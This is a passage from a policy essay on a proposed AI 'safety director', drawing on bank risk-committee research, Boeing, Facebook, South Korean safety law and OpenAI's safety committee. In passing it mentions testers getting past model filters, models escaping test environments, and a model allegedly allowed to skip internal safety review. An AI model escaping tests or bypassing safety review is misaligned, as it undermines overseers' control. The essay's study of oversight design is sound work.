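A harder problem is that the law also applied to the comparison group. Once regulators started asking about risk committees, the 38 banks may have taken their existing ones more seriously. The subtraction would cancel any improvement common to both groups, even if the law had caused it. The average bank's filings used the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but the researchers found no sign that the increase was greater at banks that had to create a committee or appoint an officer.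 They acknowledge that some of the extra discussion could have been for show.

### Why the studies reach different results

Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that their study measured something different from Ellul and Yerramilli's. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit officer or chief compliance officer as a chief risk officer if the job covered the whole company, and a joint audit and risk committee as a risk committee. By those definitions, every bank in their sample had a risk committee every year. They therefore compared strong arrangements with weak ones, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that had to create an arrangement with banks that already had one.

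Both results could be correct if risk officers reduce risk only when they have real power. In that case, a law with detailed rules on a safety director's access and powers could still help. But even officers with real power may have little effect, and well-run banks may simply be more likely to have them. Detailed rules would then achieve no more than vague ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to study a law that forced reluctant companies to give an officer real power, which the Dodd-Frank Act did not clearly do.

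In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) studied voluntary and required risk committees at large US banks from 2003 to 2018. They treated committees created before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as a response to the law.

| Measure | Banks with voluntary committees | Banks with required committees |
|---|---|---|
| Share-price falls on the worst days | Smaller | No clear change |
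| Ordinary swings in share price | Larger | No clear change |
| Bad loans, when more committee members had risk expertise | Fewer | No clear change |
| Shareholders' return for the risk taken, when more members had risk expertise | Higher | No clear change |

Among banks with voluntary committees, raising the share of members with risk expertise from none to half was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of a bank's assets. That is fairly large, since bad loans at banks with committees averaged about 0.5% of assets. A master's degree in business or finance was enough to count as expertise. Among banks required to have committees, more expertise was associated with larger loan losses and higher profits, so those banks may have used their experts to take more risk.

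In 2006, 24 of the 61 large banks in the sample had a voluntary risk committee, and they got through the financial crisis no better than the others. Hines and Peters (2015), as summarised by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, studied financial companies that voluntarily formed risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

Required committees may have had disappointing results because the banks did not want oversight or because they did not need more of it. The difference matters a great deal for AI. Stulz and colleagues think the banks probably did not need more. The banks that created committees early were larger and more complex and had less capital to absorb losses. A bank that mostly lends to local businesses can judge its risks from ordinary accounts, which the audit committee already checks. A bank that trades complicated contracts also needs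 forecasts that are not in the accounts, and somebody has to check whether those forecasts are reliable.

If that explains the results, frontier developers are more like the banks that benefited. A director could not learn from a company's accounts whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The case for a safety director would be weaker at a company that already had several directors able to judge such risks. The bank studies hint at this, since banks with more financial experience on their boards tended to have weaker risk management departments, possibly because they saw one as a substitute for the other.

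But some banks may have avoided a committee because the chief executive did not want one. In one analysis, Stulz and colleagues found that banks were less likely to have a committee if a larger share of the directors had joined after the current chief executive took over. The analysis accounted for the banks' size, complexity and capital, so these banks probably did not go without a committee only because they had less need for one. A law would be most needed where a chief executive resists oversight, but it would also be least likely to work as intended there, because he would have a strong reason to fill the new post with someone who would not challenge him.

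Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers on the Dodd-Frank study, concludes from it that some oversight arrangements might work better if companies tailored them to their own problems. That advice suits an industry where most companies want to control the danger, but it is less convincing where companies can profit from a risk that falls mostly on other people.

Some evidence also favours regulating what a board does instead of which posts it has. *Risk governance* examines US banks that adopted new practices after regulators raised their standards. Banks whose boards worked with a stated risk appetite, meaning a decision about how much risk the bank was prepared to take, performed significantly better. This is only an association, so the best-run banks may have been the first to adopt the practice. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be the limits that Campos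 and colleagues recommend setting before training.

### What risk committees do with their time

Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees in 2017, mostly by phone and for about two hours each, because share prices cannot show whether a committee challenges anybody. The chairs described working directly with the chief risk officer, often between meetings, and none described a chief executive interfering. One said that as the relationship improves, surprises "end up being communicated early". None of the chairs whose committees existed because of the Dodd-Frank Act said they would return the work to the audit committee if the law allowed it.

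The interviews suggest that these committees did real work, but the chairs were describing their own performance, and those who agreed to a long interview were probably more engaged than most. The chairs also said their committees rarely disagreed with management about risk policy, giving an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Managers may have dealt with most problems before the meeting, or the committees may have been easily satisfied.

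The chairs said their committees spent an average of 54% of their meeting time on regulation, much of it preparing for inspections or dealing with what inspectors had found. Stulz and colleagues think this leaves less time for other risks, though their evidence on whether it crowded out attention to new dangers was mixed. If the same happened to a safety director who worked two days a week, she would have about one day left for the models. A law that required her to sign many certificates could easily make her worse at noticing dangers the certificates didn't cover.

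### Whether a risk officer makes everyone else less careful

Some evidence from banking supports the argument that people relax once a colleague is in charge of safety. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that they took on more risk after hiring a chief risk officer, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues. The study measured risk by the banks' use of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The three researchers attribute the increase to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to take liberties afterwards. For example, a trader might take larger risks because the bank now employs someone to manage them.

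This is hard to reconcile with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding, from almost the same years, that strong risk management was associated with lower tail risk. Perhaps risk officers reassure their colleagues, and only powerful officers restrain them enough to outweigh the reassurance. Derivatives are also an imperfect measure of risk-taking, because banks use some of them to reduce risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that requiring banks to appoint a risk officer had no significant effect on derivatives trading, but they had only four such banks to study.

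Directors, like traders, may become less careful about risk. Stulz and colleagues list this as a drawback of risk committees, since directors who are not on the committee may stop thinking about risk. They also cite earlier research in which giving board committees formal authority sometimes made directors communicate less well and companies perform worse. None of these studies measured whether the other directors read their board papers less carefully. Still, the evidence gives the worry some support, and it strengthens the case for requiring every director to respond to the safety director's main concern before voting.

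### Two British approaches

The American studies measure whether banks became safer, not whether it became easier to hold someone responsible when something went wrong. British banking law is meant to make that easier. Since 2016, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks have had to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can personally penalise the manager responsible for that area if they can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

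A similar statement could easily record how a safety director and a named safety officer divide their duties. It is much harder to establish whether the British regime has made banks safer, because it began for all of them on the same date, leaving no similar British banks outside it for comparison.

British policy on workplace accidents came closer to requiring a safety director. In 2001 the Health and Safety Commission, then responsible for workplace safety policy, published guidance asking boards to name one of their members as health and safety director. No general legal duty followed, so boards could ignore the request. As with the voluntary bank committees, a lower injury rate at companies that followed the guidance would not show that the directors made the difference, because careful companies were probably more likely to appoint one. But injuries are common enough to count, so a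 safety director's effect is easier to measure in workplace safety than in AI.

### What carries over to AI

Banks can estimate many of their risks from decades of loan repayment records, but frontier developers have no such records for catastrophes caused by AI. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul 2015), a review of the research on banks, describes a similar lack of data before the financial crisis. Many of the mortgage securities banks bought were new, so there was little data on how they would behave if house prices fell in several states at once. Estimates depended heavily on judgement, which made it easier for office politics to influence decisions. Executives could cite the weak data as a reason to give the risk manager's opinion less weight.

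Ellul argues that an independent risk function matters most in these circumstances. He mentions David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the US mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to warn its senior managers about subprime and other risky loans but could not restrain them. Andrukonis needed some way to stop them, or at least slow them down, because better information alone would not have been enough. A safety director who could only advise might be in the same position, especially since she would usually have even less data to support her case.

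A safety-director law would also be very hard to evaluate because AI catastrophes are rare. Researchers can measure a bank's risk even in quiet years by looking at its worst 5% of trading days. Suppose that each of six frontier developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that appointing safety directors would halve it. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 55% without the directors and 74% with them. Ten quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that the directors had helped, even though halving the risk would be a large benefit.

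Researchers would have to count more common events, such as failed safety tests, models that escape their test environments, and delayed releases. These counts could also be misleading. A good safety director would encourage engineers to report near misses, so the recorded number might rise in her first year even as the company became safer. The number might also fall under a bad director without the company becoming safer. Independent testers would provide a much better comparison if they ran the same tests at every developer before and after the law took effect.

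The bank studies also measure success mostly from the shareholders' point of view, through share prices, profits and unpaid loans. Stulz and colleagues argue that a risk committee can work well without reducing risk. They say its purpose is to stop the bank taking unprofitable risks, and that a board that trusts its information may reasonably take more of the profitable ones. This makes the Dodd-Frank results weaker evidence against the committees, which may have helped banks choose their risks better.

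This makes the findings more worrying as a guide to AI. An AI company's board might learn from its safety director that a model was unlikely to cause the company serious legal trouble, and release it sooner than it otherwise would have. The director would have served the shareholders well, but the danger to everyone else would have grown. Better information protects outsiders only if the board has to act on the harm to them.

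Regulators also supervise banks much more closely than they do AI developers. Inspectors visit regularly and can read the risk committee's minutes, so a bank would find it fairly hard to keep a committee that never met or never asked a question. If required committees had no measurable effect on risk even then, an AI company that nobody inspected could probably satisfy a similar law while changing very little. But capital rules and inspections had already limited the risks banks could take, which may have left the new committees with little to improve. A frontier developer faces fewer outside limits, so a capable safety director could correct much more there if the law gave her enough power.

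## Boeing, Facebook and South Korea: safety and compliance roles created under legal pressure

The cases of Boeing, Facebook and South Korea show more clearly than statistics on dozens of banks how a safety role can fail inside a particular company. Boeing, Facebook and many South Korean employers created such roles after deaths or alleged lawbreaking, under pressure from shareholders, a regulator or a new criminal law. At Boeing, employees' warnings did not always enter the system meant to pass them up the hierarchy. Facebook's regulator accused the company of breaking the order that had created its new posts. South Korean companies appointed safety officers partly to protect their chief executives from punishment, but the courts mostly refused to hold the officers responsible in the chief executives' place.

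All three cases are well known because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often such roles fail. An accident that a safety committee prevented would not lead to a lawsuit. It is also impossible to tell from these cases whether things would have been worse without the roles. They are most useful as examples of how a company can bypass a safety role or use it to protect the wrong person.

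### Boeing's safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The model was grounded for 20 months and returned to service after Boeing improved its software and training, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication.

Boeing's directors began changing the board during the grounding. From April to August 2019, a temporary committee reviewed how the company designed and developed its aeroplanes. That year, the board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee of directors to oversee product safety from design to maintenance. The board also separated the jobs of chair and chief executive, and made safety experience a criterion for choosing directors. This chronology comes from *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's report to the US aviation regulator,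 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Formally, the committee had good access to information. The head of a new product safety organisation reported to both the committee and the chief engineer, and the directors who set executives' pay had to consult the committee about safety. In 2021 Boeing added a chief aerospace safety officer, who reported to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. The panel's account mentions no power for the committee to halt production or delay a delivery, so if the committee had safety concerns, it would apparently have had to persuade managers or the full board to act.

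### The oversight duty, from *Caremark* to Boeing

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. They relied on directors' duty of oversight, which a Delaware judge set out in 1996 in a case about illegal payments to doctors by Caremark, a healthcare company. The judge approved a modest settlement in that case because he thought Caremark's directors had probably done enough.

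Under later rulings, directors breach the duty only if they make no real effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. In either case shareholders have to show bad faith, so a careless mistake is not enough.

Suits of this kind usually failed before the two sides exchanged any evidence. The Blue Bell ruling, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, showed that shareholders could get past that stage if the board seemed to have neglected a risk central to the whole business.

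In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to aeroplanes and refused to dismiss the claims against Boeing's directors. She described the first crash as a red flag that the board should have heeded "but instead ignored", in a passage quoted by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders. At that stage she had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the directors had breached their duty. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the ruling in a series of cases in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable for failing to oversee a company's core risks.

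No court decided that, because the directors settled for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid all of it. The money went to Boeing, not to the families of the people who died, because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. A safety director worried about being sued under the oversight duty would probably be reassured that insurers covered the settlement.

According to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that acted for shareholders, the settlement also required Boeing to elect another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. At least three directors had to have relevant knowledge or experience. Boeing also had to write the separation of chair and chief executive into its bylaws and run an ombudsperson programme for five years, to give employees another way to raise safety concerns.

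The ombudsperson would be a "neutral third party" for employees who feared retaliation, but would report to the chief aerospace safety officer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. Employees might reasonably have doubted the neutrality of someone who reported to an executive. The terms also required expertise on the board but did not make any one person answerable for using it, so none of the expert directors was necessarily a safety director.

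### Whether a safety director would make a breach easier to prove

Appointing a safety director would make one kind of breach harder to prove and the other easier. If the director reported regularly, shareholders could hardly argue that the board had no reporting system, unless they could show that the system was a sham.

Shareholders would have a better chance of showing that the board had ignored a warning, because the safety director's reports, like an auditor's under the White House accord, would show what the other directors knew and when. Delaware law lets shareholders demand a company's books and records before they sue. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) therefore stresses that boards should document their safety oversight in records they can hand over. This advice is meant to protect directors, but shareholders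 could also use those records against them.

Suppose that Northmere, the invented AI company, released its model although testers had got past the filters in 12% of attempts, and that an attack followed. If the safety director had reported this result to the board and the minutes recorded no response, shareholders would have a strong case. If the minutes showed that the directors had questioned the safety team for an hour, consulted an outside expert and then voted for the release, the directors would probably win despite the attack. If managers had withheld the result from the safety director, the board could argue that it had a reporting system and had received no warning.

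Because the duty leaves directors free to accept a lawful risk, it might even encourage them to ask a few questions, mainly to have them recorded in the minutes, and then ignore the safety advice they receive. The safety director would be in the most awkward position, because she could least plausibly claim not to have understood the report.

### What happened at Boeing afterwards

On 5 January 2024, more than four years after the board created its safety committee, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused doorway) came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024) points out that Boeing's safety management was already under review. Congress had ordered the review in 2020, and the expert panel had begun work in March 2023. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys and held over 250 interviews.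 It was not asked to investigate particular accidents, so its findings do not establish why the door plug came off.

In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety (Koenig, 2024). Boeing's written procedures matched international standards, but they were complicated and changed constantly, and many employees did not know their own part in them. Between 2022 and 2023 the company revised its main safety manual, explaining the change only as "Major Rewrite". Employees also doubted that the new programme would last.

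Safety concerns could fail to reach the board for several reasons. In 2019 Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, but employees distrusted its promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. The managers did not consistently enter these concerns into the safety system. Some managers who decided on pay and promotion might also have to investigate complaints from within their own reporting chain. If a supervisor did not pass on a concern, the board committee could have remained unaware of it even after reading every paper it received.

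A safety director's right to see all written objections from staff would not have helped much at Boeing, because some objections were never put into documents that anyone tracked. The right to speak to employees in private would be more useful, because she could compare what engineers told her with what the company had recorded. If five engineers described a problem that was missing from the company's records, she would learn both about the problem and that the company had failed to record it.

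The panel also looked at how Boeing factored safety into executives' bonuses. Product safety accounted for about 4.3% of the annual award for 2022, even though the board's safety committee advised on the measures. A committee can therefore have a formal say in pay and still have little effect on how much executives gain from meeting their other targets.

Boeing had detailed procedures for judging the safety of its products but none for identifying which business decisions affected safety, so some of those decisions could go without any safety review. A frontier AI developer would have the same gap if its board reviewed the release of a model but not the earlier decision to move half the testers to another project or to promise a customer a launch date. A safety director who attends the whole board meeting, rather than only the item on safety, is more likely to catch such decisions.

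The results were better for the more than 1,000 Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. These employees are in a difficult position when an inspection threatens the schedule. Boeing separated their unit from the design engineers and business units in 2021, and the FAA panel concluded that this had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still affect the employees' pay and furlough ranking, and some employees reported that their bosses had begun to treat them differently. The panel asked Boeing for data on whether these reforms worked, but Boeing supplied none.

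The board's safety committee may still have challenged managers and improved their plans in ways that outsiders could not see. The panel's section on the board relies on the company's notice to shareholders, which lists what directors did but not what they argued about. The panel also quotes James Reason, a scholar of industrial accidents, who wrote that a safety culture emerges gradually from persistent practical measures, so five years may have been too short for one to form. The evidence does show that the board could add a committee, an officer and a reporting portal without gaining the trust of the people whose warnings it needed. In September 2024 the regulator accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

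### Facebook's privacy committee

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required Facebook to create new compliance roles after an earlier order had failed. In 2012 the FTC had ordered the company to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have outsiders assess it. In 2019 the Justice Department alleged that Facebook had broken that order in three ways, including by misrepresenting how far users could control the privacy of their data, according to the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause*. Facebook settled for $5 billion and accepted a stricter order, which the FTC issued in 2020.

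The new order required Facebook to create a privacy committee of independent directors and to appoint compliance officers whom only that committee could remove. This gave the officers more protection than most compliance staff have. Even Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, who controlled most of the shareholders' votes, could not dismiss them. He and the officers also had to certify separately that the company was obeying the order. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before introducing it, as Courthouse News reported, and an independent assessor had to check whether the whole privacy programme worked.

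In May 2023 the Commission accused the company, by then Meta, of failing to comply fully. The assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, which the Commission considered broad and significant enough to pose substantial risks to the public, according to an FTC press release. The Commission also alleged that Facebook had broken a 2018 promise to stop sharing users' private data with outside developers in some circumstances. It voted 3–0 to demand that Meta explain why the order should not become stricter. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya attached a statement of reservations that discussed the coding errors behind some of the alleged violations.

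Meta called the action a "political stunt" and vowed to fight it, according to JD Supra (2023). The Commission described its findings as preliminary, and Meta had a right to answer them, so they are much weaker evidence of failure than a court judgment would be. A coalition of campaign groups nevertheless wrote, in a letter published by the privacy organisation EPIC, that the 2020 attempt to restrain Meta appeared to have been ineffective.

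That conclusion goes further than the public evidence allows. The Commission blacked out so much of its document that, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted, outsiders cannot tell which gaps the assessor found. They also cannot tell whether the privacy committee knew about the gaps or how it responded if it did. Some of the alleged conduct probably began before the committee existed, since the Commission said the conduct violated the 2012 order as well as the 2020 one. The assessor worked under the 2020 order, so its discovery of the weaknesses could equally suggest that part of the arrangement was working.

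The case suggests that even a company with an independent committee and well-protected officers needs someone to test its system from outside. A coding error can expose private data while every report to the directors looks correct. Likewise, a safety director could discover a faulty safety filter in an AI model only if somebody tried to get past it. The White House accord, like Facebook's arrangement, combines a board committee with an external auditor, but under the accord no agency can penalise a company for ignoring the auditor.

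The Commission also proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have given an outsider something close to the power to stop product launches at Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's supporters could fairly object that a minor change to a photo filter would then depend on the state of a huge compliance programme. A better version for an AI law would limit the outsider's confirmation to the particular model and the few tests that bear on severe harm, so that a weakness in one product did not hold up all the others.

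### South Korea's chief safety officers

South Korea tried to change companies by making senior managers personally accountable for serious accidents. Its Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect on 27 January 2022 (Hwang, 2024, *Initial decisions on the Serious Accidents Punishment Act*). The Act covers a person who represents the business and has overall charge of it "or" a person of equivalent standing who is in charge of safety. It was unclear whether the "or" meant that prosecutors had to choose between the two.

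Even before the act took effect, companies appointed separate chief safety officers so that the chief executive would escape punishment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Both CEO and CSO Can Be Indicted*. An officer appointed for this reason might do excellent work, but the company cared most about whom prosecutors would charge after a death, and a weak officer could shield the chief executive as well as a strong one. These appointments are a real example of the worry that a company will shift responsibility for safety onto one person.

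The tactic could also backfire. In a report issued about a year after the act took effect, the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry counted 211 serious accidents, of which 163 were still under investigation and 31 had been prosecuted. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KCCI Proposes Step-by-Step Response Measures for Major Industrial Accidents*, investigators tended to pursue the chief executive even where the company had a safety officer, and they viewed the appointment as an attempt to protect him.

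### How the courts treated the safety officers

The courts were just as sceptical for more than three years. *중대재해처벌법상 ‘경영책임자등’의 범위에 관한 판례 분석* (2026), a Korean study of whom judges treat as the responsible manager, examined 53 lower-court rulings issued through July 2025. Judges identified the chief executive, who had the final say and the power to supervise others. They never treated the safety officer as the responsible manager in his own right. The study adds that prosecutors must still prove the other elements of the crime to convict a responsible manager.

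According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the Suwon District Court has said that a safety officer is responsible only if the officer can decide independently on organisation, staff and budget for safety, with authority equal to the chief executive's. If the chief executive keeps the final decision, the title alone does not make the officer responsible.

The case behind this explanation, apparently the one about the battery maker Aricell, shows how closely judges may look at who really ran a company. A fire at Aricell's factory killed 23 people in June 2024. The chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, claimed during the investigation that his son was the head of management, but a court had Park arrested anyway, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea* (2024). In the case that Shin & Kim summarise without names, the court held that the chief executive was still in charge,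 although he had left daily business to another man. He had dealt personally with loans, appointments and orders, received weekly reports, chat messages and phone calls about important matters, and sometimes given specific instructions.

The Yeoju branch of the Suwon court was the first to accept the opposite argument, when it acquitted a chief executive on 19 December 2025. It considered the company's chief safety officer to be the responsible manager, according to Shin & Kim's *중대재해처벌법 위반사건에서 대표이사가 아닌 안전보건최고책임자(CSO)를 경영책임자로 보아 대표이사에게 무죄를 선고한 첫 판결* (2026). The company was the main contractor on a building site in Icheon where a subcontractor's worker died in March 2023, when his head became trapped between a metal structure and the safety rail of his raised platform. Prosecutors had argued, among other things, that the chief executive should have checked at least every six months whether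 the site's safety manager was doing the job properly.

One lower-court ruling does not overturn the pattern of the earlier 53, but if other courts follow it, companies will be able to protect a chief executive by giving the safety officer real authority. That might be a reasonable outcome, since supporters of a safety director also want somebody other than the chief executive to control the budget and staff for safety. But a company could give the officer these powers in its written rules while the chief executive keeps exercising them by phone. Judges would then have to look at messages and meetings, as the Suwon court did, rather than at the organisation chart.

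The Sampyo group case shows that senior executives can also escape responsibility. A pile of stone waste collapsed at a quarry in Yangju and killed three workers. Prosecutors charged the group's chairman as the responsible manager because he received reports about the quarry company and sometimes gave it instructions. They charged the quarry company's chief executive, its safety officer and the site manager under other laws. The court acquitted the chairman in February 2026, reasoning that the responsible manager is normally the chief executive, unless somebody else runs the business so thoroughly that the chief executive can hardly carry out his legal duties (Shin & Kim's *대표이사가 아닌 계열사 총괄회장은 특수한 경우가 아닌 이상, 중대재해처벌법상 경영책임자에 해당하지 않는다는* (2026)).

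The court also acquitted the former chief executive. It found too little evidence that he had ordered work without the required safety measures or known it was happening, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court*. Both acquittals may have been right on the evidence, but they meant that neither the head of the group nor the head of the company was convicted. The same could easily happen at an AI developer that belongs to a large group, as Google DeepMind does, if the law required a safety director at one level while executives at another made the decisions.

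Penalties have also shrunk on appeal. Aricell's chief executive first received 15 years in prison, then the heaviest sentence under the act, but an appeal court reduced it to four in April 2026 (Kang, 2026, *S. Korea*). By May, The Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* described a broader trend in which judges wanted proof of how an executive's particular instructions or use of authority had led to the accident. That standard would be very hard to meet after an AI catastrophe, where thousands of training choices and a criminal's misuse of the model might lie between a boardroom decision and the harm.

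Requiring such proof could also tempt chief executives to ask fewer questions. The weekly reports and chat messages helped the Suwon court to hold one chief executive responsible, while the lack of proof that he knew what was happening helped the former head of the quarry company to go free. The Korean act partly removes this temptation by requiring chief executives to check on safety regularly, so that failing to find out can itself be an offence. A safety-director law would need a similar duty for the chief executive, such as confirming in writing before each major release that he has read the director's objections.

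An independent safety director with one vote would fail the Suwon court's test for responsibility, since she would control neither the company's safety staff nor its main safety budget. The chief executive would therefore have a weak defense if he tried to shift legal responsibility to her. His defense would be much stronger if she could veto releases, because he could say that she had the final decision. A clause keeping the whole board responsible for safety could prevent this if it also covered the chief executive. Companies would then gain no legal advantage from giving her real authority, so the law would have to specify her powers.

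## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release

OpenAI already has something close to a safety director who can stop a release. Zico Kolter, who is not an employee, chairs a board committee that can halt the release of any OpenAI model, and agreements with two state attorneys general protect that power. He has testified that the committee formally delayed models twice. But the company's most serious known safety failure of 2026 happened during internal testing, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs beforehand.

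### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors used a much more drastic power on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

Some of those directors testified in 2026 in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has a rival AI company. Helen Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than any single act. Lopatto (2026) reported that she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Natasha McCauley testified that the directors had little confidence that they knew enough to make informed decisions, according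 to Courthouse News. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with it (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Zilis was hardly a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account fits Toner's.

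Executives also had complaints about Altman. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence against him (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Murati had still wanted him to stay, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. When questioned about the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked Musk's lawyer to direct him to specific testimony or said he was not aware of them. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*).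 The case was about the company's charitable commitments, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

The independent review attributed the dispute to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about safety, but the testimony makes that distinction seem less clear. Directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. If a director learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, her vote could not have affected how or when the company released it. This is probably the clearest real example of the information problem that a safety director is supposed to solve.

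The crisis also showed that a legal power can be of little use if exercising it threatens employees' jobs and savings. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but employees and investors could force them to reverse the decision. Delaying one model for a few weeks threatens far less, so a committee can do it more than once without provoking a revolt.

### From giving advice to stopping releases

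OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and at first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman helped lead it with directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. He would have been advising the board on releases that he was also responsible for as chief executive. The company's chief scientist and head of security were also members, and the committee's first task was a 90-day review of existing safety practices (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model*). That September the board gave the committee formal authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models, and Kolter took over as its leader.

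The committee gained firmer legal backing because OpenAI wanted to reorganise. Not For Private Gain, a campaign coalition that follows the restructuring, says OpenAI's original plan, announced in December 2024, was for an ordinary public benefit corporation and an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. California and Delaware supervise charities, so their attorneys general could have objected to the plan. In October 2025 they let a revised plan go ahead, subject to conditions.

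Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the commercial company. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when the model is within the company's risk limits. The foundation must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes parallel commitments that Delaware secured.

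Both agreements also require the commercial company's directors, on safety and security, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. This goes much further than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance several interests. If Northmere had such a rule, its directors could not cite the $30 million in lost sales as a reason to release the model with weak filters. Directors who wanted the sales could still argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, which would be bad for humanity.

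A public official can enforce these promises, unlike those in the White House accord. Disputes under the California memorandum go to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. Senior people from the company must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. But the states had this leverage only because OpenAI began as a charity and needed their cooperation to reorganise. They could not easily demand the same from a developer that had always been an ordinary company, so similar promises would require either a law or the developer's agreement.

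### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026.

The agreements require the committee's chair, Kolter, to be a director of the foundation but not of the company, so he does not have to both help run the business and judge its safety. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings as an observer, and the company must send him everything it regularly sends its directors, plus any additional information it gives them about safety and security. He is a voting director of the foundation, which holds the power to halt a release.

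The separation applies only to the chair. Only Kolter and Christiano sit on the foundation's board alone, so any other committee member must sit on both boards. If the three directors who served with Kolter in 2024 are all still on the committee, they could outvote him and Christiano three to two. The nine directors on both boards are also a large majority of the foundation's board, which could presumably replace the committee's members. The foundation would have to warn California about a change in the committee's authority, but it is less clear whether it would have to do so for a change in membership.

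Ellen Aprill, a law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Some also have their own business interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed how far OpenAI has kept its promises to the two states and found that six of the foundation's ten directors before Christiano's appointment had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties don't show that anyone made a bad decision, but a strict law on safety directors would probably bar people with such ties from the post.

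In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter's later testimony about delayed models is some evidence against that view.

The chair is entitled to the information the company's directors receive, but if managers do not tell the directors about a failed test, he has no automatic right to hear about it. This gap would have mattered in 2023. The foundation can ask for access to the company's employees and models when it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the foundation's board makes the final decision if the two sides disagree. A determined chair could therefore look for problems himself if he had enough time and some reason to suspect them.

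### Paul Christiano's appointment

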